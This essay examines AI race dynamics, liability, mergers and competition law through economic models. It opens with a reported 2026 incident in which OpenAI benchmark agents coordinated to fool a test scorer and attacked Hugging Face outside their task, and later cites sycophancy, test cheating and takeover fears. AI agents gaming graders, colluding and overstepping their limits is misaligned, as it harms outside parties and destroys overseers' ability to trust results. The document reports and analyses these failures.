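In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to deceive a grader and harmed another company in the process. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed environment, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the agents had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

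OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate for six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents seemed to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked more than they wanted to steal its answers. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. These agents believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to fool it.

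The scorer did not check in the way the models expected. They also went ahead with the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. It also fits METR's pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way.

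But some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and many joined the attack because they were inclined to help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do either. Perhaps they had learned to value success at the test in general, or perhaps training had made them cooperative and the group happened to be cooperating on cheating. It isn't possible to tell which from their reasoning, because a model's account of its motives may not be accurate.

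### How much of the bridging argument the attack supports

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proves this, the attack would be a nearly complete example of the bridging argument. OpenAI has yet to answer the allegation in court. Some of the argument's steps have much better evidence than others.

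Step 1 (being first is profitable) and step 2 (speed and safety draw on the same resources) are well supported as general claims about OpenAI. The company needs revenue to meet its commitments, and monitoring its agents uses computing power that could run more of them. Neither fact shows why OpenAI set up this particular test as it did.

Step 3 is the claim that competition leads a company to trim safety. There is better evidence that OpenAI trimmed safety than that competition was the cause. OpenAI has acknowledged that it ran the test without its usual safeguards and that its monitoring missed the attack. The state adds that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames OpenAI's wish to grow and develop models quickly, but a company can be careless without being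 in a race. Internal messages in which managers discussed a rival's release date and decided not to fix the test environment would be much better evidence that competition was the cause. If such messages exist, they might come out in the lawsuit.

The attack is very good evidence for step 4's claim that companies build misaligned systems. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents knew it was outside their task. The attack is much weaker evidence about what made the agents misaligned. Training that rewards a passing score and gives no credit for reporting that a task is impossible would favour agents that keep trying anything to pass. Customers also like agents that don't give up, so companies could have a commercial reason to train them to persist. Nobody outside OpenAI has traced the attack to any such reward.

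The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also wants them to be able to suggest experiments in which a developer removes part of the data and checks whether the behaviour changes. If agents trained without certain tasks no longer attacked anyone, investigators could then ask whether OpenAI had included those tasks for commercial reasons.

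Step 5, that outsiders bear much of the harm, has clear support. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and it detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. But OpenAI has faced consequences too. It slowed its development of new models, and Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California is seeking civil penalties and a court order, which would make OpenAI bear more of the consequences.

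California's case is mainly about insufficient checking. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough oversight, which a company could do regardless of what made its models dangerous. California could therefore win without showing that commercial goals influenced what the agents learned.

### Who gains when a model games its score

GPT-4o's flattery and the attack on Hugging Face both began with a gap between what a score measured and what OpenAI wanted. The flattery counts as a kind of reward hacking, because the model earned approval without giving the help OpenAI wanted the ratings to measure. But OpenAI's interests were very different in the two cases.

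Flattery can be good for business for a while, because a flattered user gives a high rating, comes back and may keep paying. A company that watches only ratings and renewals will think that things are going well. Llama's false sales pitches can also be good for business, as long as nobody catches the seller. A model that learns this kind of behaviour serves the company's short-term interest more exclusively than the company intended, so O'Reilly's claim that AI systems inherit their owners' objectives is fairly accurate here.

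The claim that commercial training goals make models misaligned is much less accurate about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and agents that fooled the scorer would have made the results unreliable. A business that buys a coding assistant is also harmed if the assistant tampers with the tests and leaves the program broken, and the developer is harmed when the business complains or cancels. This kind of reward hacking is a failure to train a model to serve a company's interest.

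If a company could measure exactly how much each answer added to this month's profit, and trained its model on that, the model would have no reason to hand over broken code that lost customers. But it would still flatter people if flattery kept them subscribed this month. A better measure of what the company wants would therefore reduce the broken code, but could leave the flattery unchanged or make it worse. To stop the flattery, the company would have to want something other than this month's profit, such as the good of its users, or next year's profit if users eventually tire of being flattered.

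Developers can also profit from reward hacking if customers can't tell good work from work that only looks good, which Redwood Research suspects is already a problem. A business that pays for a polished but unreliable analysis, and never finds out, is as profitable for the developer as one that pays for a flattering chatbot. The developer then has less reason to look for reward hacking.

Commercial pressure might also cause reward hacking by rushing the teams that build training tasks. A team that has to build thousands of tasks in a few weeks will make mistakes, and each flawed grader or impossible task gives a model more practice at cheating. OpenAI's impossible tasks were such a mistake, though they were in a test rather than in training. But careful teams also make these mistakes, and nobody has compared how often rushed and unrushed teams make them.

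The evidence that profit can shape what a model learns is therefore strongest for flattery and deceptive selling, while the takeover that Christiano fears would come from models that learn to game their graders. People who blame profit for that risk need to show that the two are linked. Training a model to please its users may teach it a more general habit of pleasing whoever scores it, a habit that cheating on tests seems to have strengthened in gpt-oss-120b. Researchers could test this by using Højmark and colleagues' method on a chatbot before and after training it on thumbs-up ratings. If the chatbot followed its grader more closely afterwards, a company that used those ratings to keep its subscribers would also be teaching its models the habit that worries Christiano.

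## Whether fewer and larger AI companies would be safer

If companies cut safety work because rivals are close behind, removing some of the rivals should make AI safer. This conclusion is awkward for critics of corporate power, who usually want more competition. Two AI companies could also use this argument to defend a merger.

The case for fewer AI companies rests on the idea that competition leads developers to check their models less. A monopolist could train its models on the same flawed scores as a company with rivals, so a merger would have to make AI safer by giving developers more time and more reason to be careful. Several recent economic models give conflicting results on whether removing a rival helps.

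### How extra companies shift resources towards speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

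A simpler example with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a disaster equals the share of its own resources it spent on speed. Each company values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −1, whoever causes it. The table shows the outcome when no company can do better by changing its own spending.

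| Companies | Share of resources spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Each company's expected payoff | Payoff if it drops out and the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

A company's safety work matters only if that company wins. With five companies instead of two, its chance of winning falls from a half to a fifth, so safety work loses 60% of its value. A little extra speed loses only 36% of its value, because that value is proportional to the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing, which falls from 0.25 (½ × ½) to 0.16 (⅕ × ⅘). The next dollar is therefore better spent on speed.

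In the invented example, when there are five companies, each expects the race to do it more harm than good but expects dropping out to be worse. This happens whenever there are more than three companies, though that threshold depends entirely on the example's payoffs and is no guide to the real industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold number of companies in their own model, above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

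The critical size also determines whether better-funded companies are safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely if the industry is below the critical size, because companies put some of the money into safety, but more likely if the industry is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then offering support "so that they have room" for both safety and new capabilities, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Critics of corporate power would probably dislike this policy, which would protect a few companies and give them public help.

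Even in this model, risk depends on more than the number of developers. A public project that put safety ahead of speed would add a competitor, but it could still lower the risk by offering a safer path to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful.

### Why two rivals could be the worst number

A year earlier, one of the same three economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a single developer is safest, that two are most dangerous, and that each competitor after the second makes developers more careful.

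In one model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the developer's odds of winning a prize. But if any developer loosens its restrictions past a certain limit, which nobody knows in advance, the technology destroys everyone. Whether anyone crosses the limit depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A developer that is stricter than its rivals worsens its own odds without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally loose.

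Suppose one developer considers going slightly further than the rest. It would then determine the danger, and it would face all the extra risk however many rivals it had because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". The reward for going further falls by 36% when the number of developers rises from two to five, just as the value of speed did in the invented example. Developers are therefore more careful when they have more rivals, because the reward is smaller and the risk is almost unchanged.

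The two models differ in several ways, but changing one assumption is enough to reverse the result. In the table, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% advantage in strength improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 3%. The middle column is calculated from Polborn's formulas. The last column uses the same set-up, except that the danger depends only on the winner's restrictions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race model.

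| Developers | Chance of catastrophe if the loosest restrictions determine the danger | Chance of catastrophe if only the winner's restrictions matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 20% |

Polborn's assumption is more realistic in one respect, because several companies already have capable models in use, and any of these models could do damage, whether or not its developer is ahead. But he also assumes that all the technologies have the same hidden limit, so if the loosest one is safe, the others must be too. Real models can have different faults. If each developer's technology could fail independently, extra companies could add to the danger even as each became more careful. Five developers with a 4.5% risk each would have a 21% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 13% for two developers with a 6.7% risk each.

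Polborn's result also depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. He assumes that no developer who could survive without the prize would rather toss a coin between winning it and catastrophe. He thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, but a founder who believed that AGI would decide the future of humanity might take it.

Which company a merger eliminates may matter more than how many remain. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win determines how careful everyone is. If that developer buys a cautious rival, the danger doesn't fall and may rise. But if a cautious company buys the most reckless one and changes how it works, the remaining developers can all be more careful.

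### How far a monopolist would go

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two companies in that position.

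Each company develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Going further raises its profits and takes customers from its rival, but also raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced company's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

A monopolist in this model keeps developing the technology as long as further work raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds of losing them all. It would accept a month of work that added 2% to profits and a 1% risk of disaster, but not one that added 1% to profits and a 2% risk. Two competitors always take the technology at least as far as the monopolist would. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they stop, at the latest, when going further would not be worth the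 risk even for a company that expected its rival to stay where it was.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the monopolist stops at a technology level of about 1.9, and two competitors can reach the ceiling of about 3.5. By their formula, the chance of disaster is 44% by the time the monopolist stops and 78% by the time the competitors reach the ceiling. The values are illustrative, and the "monopolist" is a company whose rival never gets beyond the starting point. But the example shows that the monopolist's stopping point, which is the lower limit on how far competitors go, isn't necessarily safe. The monopolist accepts a 44% risk because it cares only about profit, and the potential profit outweighs that risk.

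Competitors may go past the ceiling if they can't see each other stop. A company that stops first loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed and keeps racing, so the danger continues. If each company takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, neither may be willing to stop, and both race until there is a disaster. If they learn quickly enough, both eventually stop, and the average distance they go past the ceiling is roughly proportional to the delay.

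Whether companies stop racing also depends on how much each trusts its rival to be rational. If each has a strong enough fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop together or never stop. With high trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because it has two opposite effects. A company is more willing to stop first if its rival will soon notice and follow. But it also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

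A merger would solve both problems, since a single company would have no rivals to watch or trust. Outside inspectors could also solve them by confirming that a company had stopped, provided they reported quickly and its rivals believed them. Companies may also slow down if they fear disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a related paper by the same two economists, models companies that can choose to keep pace with a steadily rising safe level of capability. In that model, a low risk of disaster leads to perpetual racing, but a high enough risk rules it out.

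### Gan's calculation for one to four companies

The strongest numerical argument for having only one company comes from Gan's economic model. In that model, a common rule for three racing companies would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Companies in the model slow down only if another month of delay would reduce the danger by some minimum amount. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. For three companies, the minimum comes from three steps:

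1. A month's delay costs a company about 0.25% of its expected value, because it would rather be paid sooner.
2. The delay costs it another 2.5% by worsening its odds of winning the commercial prize.
3. The company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, so the reduction must be three times as large as these costs, or about 8.3%.

A single company has no rival to lose the prize to and counts all the danger to its own business, so 0.25% is enough. The figures below follow from Gan's formulas.

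| Companies | Smallest reduction in hazard that justifies a month's delay | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

The chance of catastrophe increases most when a second company enters the race. Merging three companies into two would lower it by 22 percentage points, and merging the last two would lower it by another 47. Most of the safety benefit therefore requires a monopoly, which is also the outcome that critics of corporate power fear most.

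A merger into one company would remove two causes of risk at once: the contest for the prize, and companies' failure to count all the danger they add. Sharing the prize would deal mainly with the first, and making companies pay for damage mainly with the second. In Gan's main calculation, ending the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction in risk if it happens first, but only 39% if companies have already started counting all the danger they add. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, ending the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it happens first and 20% if it happens second.

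Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed speed, so these results describe a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. The fit fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes the companies in his model spend half of their computing power on research, as he assumes they do.

His conclusion also depends on safety research getting results, because delay makes AI safer in the model by giving researchers time to learn how to control later systems. If they learned nothing useful, a longer period would only prolong the danger, and neither a monopolist nor companies under a common rule would slow down. Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that research on today's models will carry over to superintelligence, would probably challenge this assumption first.

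Gan adds and removes companies without moving any chips between them. A real merger would combine two companies' chips and research teams, which the new company could use to pull further ahead. Gan also usually assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. When he assumes instead that each new company brings its own danger, companies can become more careful as others join, as in Polborn's model. But the total risk still rises with each company he adds, up to five.

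In this model, companies could get the benefits of a monopoly without merging. Gan considers a case where all the companies immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up the whole industry, so each would take into account all the danger it added. They would slow to the same 69-month pace as a monopoly. In practice, companies would be tempted to publish late or keep some results private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

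### The harm a monopolist leaves out

The 69-month pace maximizes the companies' combined profits. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses, as Fudenberg and Koh do when they calculate when a monopolist would stop. Step 5 of the bridging argument, that much of the harm falls on outsiders, therefore applies to a monopoly too, because even a company with no rivals can ignore the public's losses.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when a monopolist would release an AI system at the right time for society. The company ignores part of the harm, because it pays only for the damage it is liable for, and part of the benefit, because customers gain more from a good product than they pay for it. Its timing is right only if these two omissions are in proportion, meaning that the harm to others divided by the company's liability equals the benefit to customers divided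 by its profit.

Suppose a safe system would earn the company $10 billion and be worth another $20 billion to its customers. An unsafe one would do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $5 billion. If the company can learn nothing by waiting, it gains on average from releasing the system whenever the chance that it is unsafe is below 67%. Society gains on average only if the chance is below 37.5%. The thresholds differ because the harm to others is nine times what the company would pay, while the benefit to customers is only twice its profit. If the company had to pay a third of the damage, its threshold would also be 37.5%.

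One argument for larger AI companies is that they can pay more in damages. A small developer that causes $50 billion of damage goes bankrupt, and its victims get little, while a company worth a trillion dollars could pay them in full. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race to AGI will stop only if developers bear enough of the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile. But no company is large enough to compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and a company powerful enough to influence the law might limit its own liability.

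Choi and colleagues find that competition between two companies can make them release a technology earlier or later. If the first to release gets a lasting advantage, both may release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company can also learn whether a technology is safe from its rival's release. When tests before release are unreliable, both may wait for the other to release first, even if releasing both systems at once would maximise their combined profits. In that case, a merger could lead to an earlier release.

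In Choi and colleagues' model, neither company releases the technology early if it is dangerous enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, find that companies may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. The results differ because of who suffers in a disaster. In the first model, a disaster hurts a company through its liability, so a company that holds back can protect itself. Companies can also withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. Neither protection works against a permanent catastrophe that affects everyone.

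### Why a dominant company might be careless

A monopolist has more time to be careful but less pressure to be, because customers with no alternative can't easily leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, for which the race for market dominance leaves them little time. A merger that weakens competition might therefore reduce both the incentive to prevent common accidents and the pressure to neglect catastrophic risks. Prevention of everyday faults might suffer only a little, though. In Tsoy's model, businesses that all use a single provider's language model still compete with each other, which encourages them to invest in safety.

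With fewer companies, employees would also lose influence. Amodei says recruits put pressure on Anthropic's rivals, but that pressure works only if recruits have several offers. A researcher at a monopolist would probably be slower to resign in protest, because they couldn't work on the most capable models anywhere else.

Governments might find a dominant company harder to control. Regulators can now judge one developer's tests partly by comparing them with another's, and if a developer says a precaution is impossible, they may be able to point to a rival that already uses it. With only one developer, regulators would depend much more on what it told them. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all used its models, shutting down a model would be very disruptive, and a single fault could affect all these institutions at once.

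No company has had a monopoly on advanced AI, so there is no direct evidence that a monopolist would be careless. The Soviet nuclear industry, an imperfect comparison, had no competitors at home and few outside checks, and it kept running reactors with a known flaw. One company is safest only in theoretical models where it correctly weighs the danger to itself. A company that nobody can challenge may be more likely to misjudge that danger.

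If governments allow a monopoly, the race to win it could also become more dangerous. In Gan's model, the prize makes up half of what the three companies have at stake. If it made up three-quarters, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%, and the companies would be going as fast as the model allows. If it made up only a quarter, the chance would fall to 49%. A government that let the winner keep the whole market would enlarge the prize, and companies would respond long before anyone had won. Antitrust enforcement could have the opposite effect if companies expected it to limit what the winner could keep. Critics of corporate power therefore have a safety argument that doesn't depend on adding more companies to the race.

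### Mergers that leave a rival

No government can create a worldwide monopoly by approving mergers at home. If all the leading American developers merged, the new company would still face Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. The likely result would be two national champions. In Polborn's model, two is the worst number of companies, and in Gan's, having only two removes less than a third as much risk as a common rule would. The two champions would probably also be more hostile to each other than companies that compete only for customers.

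Without merging, it is difficult for one company to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, but this effect is limited in Gan's model. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

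The companies could also cooperate on safety while remaining separate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Felstead warns that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly be beneficial. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that agreed only on safety and pace would still have to compete for customers and staff, who could take their money or skills elsewhere.

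## Whether solving one problem would solve the other

A merger might slow the race, but it would leave one company with even more power. Other remedies could have similar side effects or address only one of the two concerns. Imagining one problem completely solved helps show what harm would remain.

### If alignment were solved

If a few companies owned the most capable AI systems, and every system did exactly what its owner intended, there would be no more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Models would also stop cheating on tests and hiding unfinished work. But any harm that a company intended or was willing to accept would continue. For example, a company that wanted its video feed to keep teenagers awake would have a feed that did this very effectively.

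Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could weaken democracy even if it works as intended. He is a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, so he isn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on the companies doing anything wrong. He borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers in California developed in the 1950s. It worked very well, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford one. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

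AI that could replace most workers would do the same on a much larger scale. Butterick expects people who lose their economic importance to lose political influence too. He also notes that income taxes supplied 48% of US government revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36%, so mass unemployment would cut revenue just as more people needed help. A government could tax the owners of AI more heavily, but it would have to overcome opposition from companies that had become much more powerful.

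Perfectly obedient AI would also remove one of the few existing checks on these companies. Executives now depend on employees who can refuse an order, resign in protest or talk to a journalist. An obedient AI workforce would do none of these things, so executives would have fewer people to persuade.

All this assumes that the systems obey their owners. If developers instead aligned them with the law, or with society as a whole, a system might refuse to help its owner deceive a regulator. But companies would have little reason to build systems that defied them unless someone outside the company required it.

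### If the profit race ended

If alignment were still unsolved but being first were no longer profitable, companies would have less reason to shorten tests, train chatbots on whatever keeps subscribers, or build agents that work without supervision. Governments might remove the profit by, for example, taxing away everything a company earned by winning.

If the profit race ended, the technical problem would remain. Training with automated graders could still teach a model to get high scores rather than do what its developers intended, and a model that detected a test could still behave differently during it. Managers could still feel pressure to approve the next step, as they did at Chernobyl. Governments could still race for military advantage, and faulty models already deployed would remain in use until someone withdrew them.

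Ending the profit race would give developers more time to look for faults in their AI systems, and how much safer this would be depends on how many they could find. It would also reduce the companies' power somewhat, since they would be less rich, but hospitals, banks and governments would still depend on their systems.

Ending the profit race would probably reduce misalignment risk, though it is unclear by how much. But solving alignment in the narrow sense would do little to restrain AI companies, and could make them harder to restrain.

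### Making developers pay

Legal liability could make a company bear more of the harm it causes outsiders. *The Suicide Region* models two rivals who must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. The winner takes the whole prize, but a misaligned system harms both equally, whoever deploys it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and the system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The table shows each rival's expected payoff for two sizes of disaster.

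| | Disaster costs each rival 500 | Disaster costs each rival 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −930 |
| Let the other deploy first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

In both columns, a company expects to lose by deploying, but it expects to lose more by waiting. Making the disaster ten times as bad doesn't change the advantage of going first, because a rival that waits suffers the disaster too. In this model, fear of a disaster therefore deters companies only if waiting offers some protection from it.

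Liability falls only on the rival who deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. If the law made that rival pay an extra 350 after a disaster, the expected cost would be 70 and the advantage would disappear. A larger prize would need a larger liability. To ensure that nobody deploys until the prize is big enough to justify the risk to the deployer, the liability has to equal the loss that each rival suffers, which is 500 here. (Tan prints a formula that would require no liability at all when the winner takes everything, but it doesn't follow from his own equations.)

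Even 500 leaves out losses to everyone except the two rivals. There may also be nobody left to collect from after a catastrophe, so Tan suggests making developers put up money in advance, for instance in escrow. In the example, a developer would have to set aside five times the value of the prize. Few could do that, so the requirement would work much like a ban on deploying until the system was safer. The rivals Tan describes are also governments, which no court could easily force to pay. Liability is better suited to companies under the same legal system.

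Insurance could help with companies that can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of larger damages doesn't make it more careful. An insurer that has to cover the rest has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to insure it. But an insured company also has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance makes AI safer only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect.

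*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by a researcher at an AI insurance company, proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, leaving routine accidents to the market. One specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. It would also put the companies in charge of the body that polices them, so critics of corporate power would probably want a regulator to supervise it.

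Liability helps limit corporate power because it gives victims and courts some control over what companies do. But it covers only harms that the law treats as wrongs. A company whose obedient AI put a million people out of work would usually owe them nothing. Expensive liability insurance could also drive out small developers, while the largest ones could easily afford it.

Shrinking the prize would address the race more directly. If the two rivals in the example shared it equally, deploying first would be worth −70 and waiting −60, so neither would hurry, but they would still keep all the money. A tax of 87.5% on the prize would also remove the advantage of going first, and the money would go to the public. The tax would have to apply to both rivals and would not address a race for military power.

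### A common rule on pace

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. A pacing rule that applied to all competitors would let a company slow down without falling behind them. In Gan's model, even a rule that delayed AI by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

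A rule limiting how fast companies develop AI would be hard to enforce. If every company obeyed it, none would gain on the others, but a company that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning. Inspectors would have to check research inside the companies as well as the models they release, since a company could speed up its own work with a powerful model it never sold.

The rule would do much less to reduce corporate power. The common pace in Gan's model is the one a cartel worried about catastrophe would choose, so companies could follow it and remain just as rich and influential. The public would gain more control if a legislature or regulator set the pace and took into account harm to people outside the companies. That authority could make it easier for a government to favour particular companies.

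### Agreements between companies and competition law

Companies could try to set a common pace themselves, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by arguing that they were beneficial. An agreement to stop developing AI models could count as a restriction on output.

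Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Form of pause | What each developer commits to | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | To pause if its own or another member's model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
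| Shared auditor | To pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed | Uncertain, though independent tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | To obey the law | None from pausing as required |

The law therefore does little to prevent a voluntary pause, but it is a serious obstacle to a binding contract. Even a promise to help a competitor could cause legal trouble. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the other project would probably require an agreement, which Felstead thinks a court might see as an illegal restriction on output.

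Most other safety cooperation is probably legal already. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But an investigation is expensive even if the companies win, and both the government and private plaintiffs can sue them. Companies also lost a source of guidance in December 2024, when the two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

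The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, but it excludes restrictions on output. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Felstead also suggests protecting companies that share information about dangerous models, as Congress did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

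Critics of corporate power have good reason to be wary of such exceptions. Companies that meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices or release dates, and each has a reason to call a convenient delay a safety measure. A legal requirement to pause avoids most of this problem because the companies don't have to negotiate. If Congress allows agreements, it could reduce the danger by having officials attend the meetings and publish the terms.

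### A public developer that puts safety first

A government could also build advanced AI itself, as in the public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider.

The earlier invented example, in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety, helps show when this would make AI safer. Suppose a public developer with five times the resources of one company joins a race between three companies. In the first and last rows that include a public developer, companies value its success at zero, as they do any other rival's.

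| | Share each company spends on speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No public developer | 25% | 25% |
| Public developer spends 5% on speed | 25% | 20% |
| The same, but companies value its success half as much as their own | 21% | 16% |
| Public developer spends 25% on speed | 29% | 27% |

A careful public developer makes AI safer mainly by winning some of the time. It helps more if the companies would be fairly content to see it win, because they then have less reason to hurry. But a public developer that rushes as much as the companies did makes the race more dangerous than it would be without one.

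Yudkowsky and Soares would probably consider the example's 5% chance of disaster far too low, even for a careful public laboratory. The government would also have to keep its developer patient for years while foreign rivals advanced. Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment suggests that the American government might not do this.

A public AI developer could do more to limit corporate power than a rule on the pace of development. Schools, hospitals and courts would have another supplier, and regulators would have their own experts to consult when a company said a precaution was impossible. But the government would own systems that obeyed it perfectly, and like a company, it would no longer depend on employees who can refuse orders. Unless courts and legislators could inspect and overrule the project, it might replace corporate power with state power.

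### From the staff letter to the White House

Employees of the leading AI companies asked for several of these remedies in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,100 people signed it at first, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Within days it had over 1,200 signatories, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

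The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They didn't call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This testimony from people who know the companies well supports step 3 of the bridging argument, but it doesn't measure how much safety work any company has cut. It also gives the signatories a reason to keep working.

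Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

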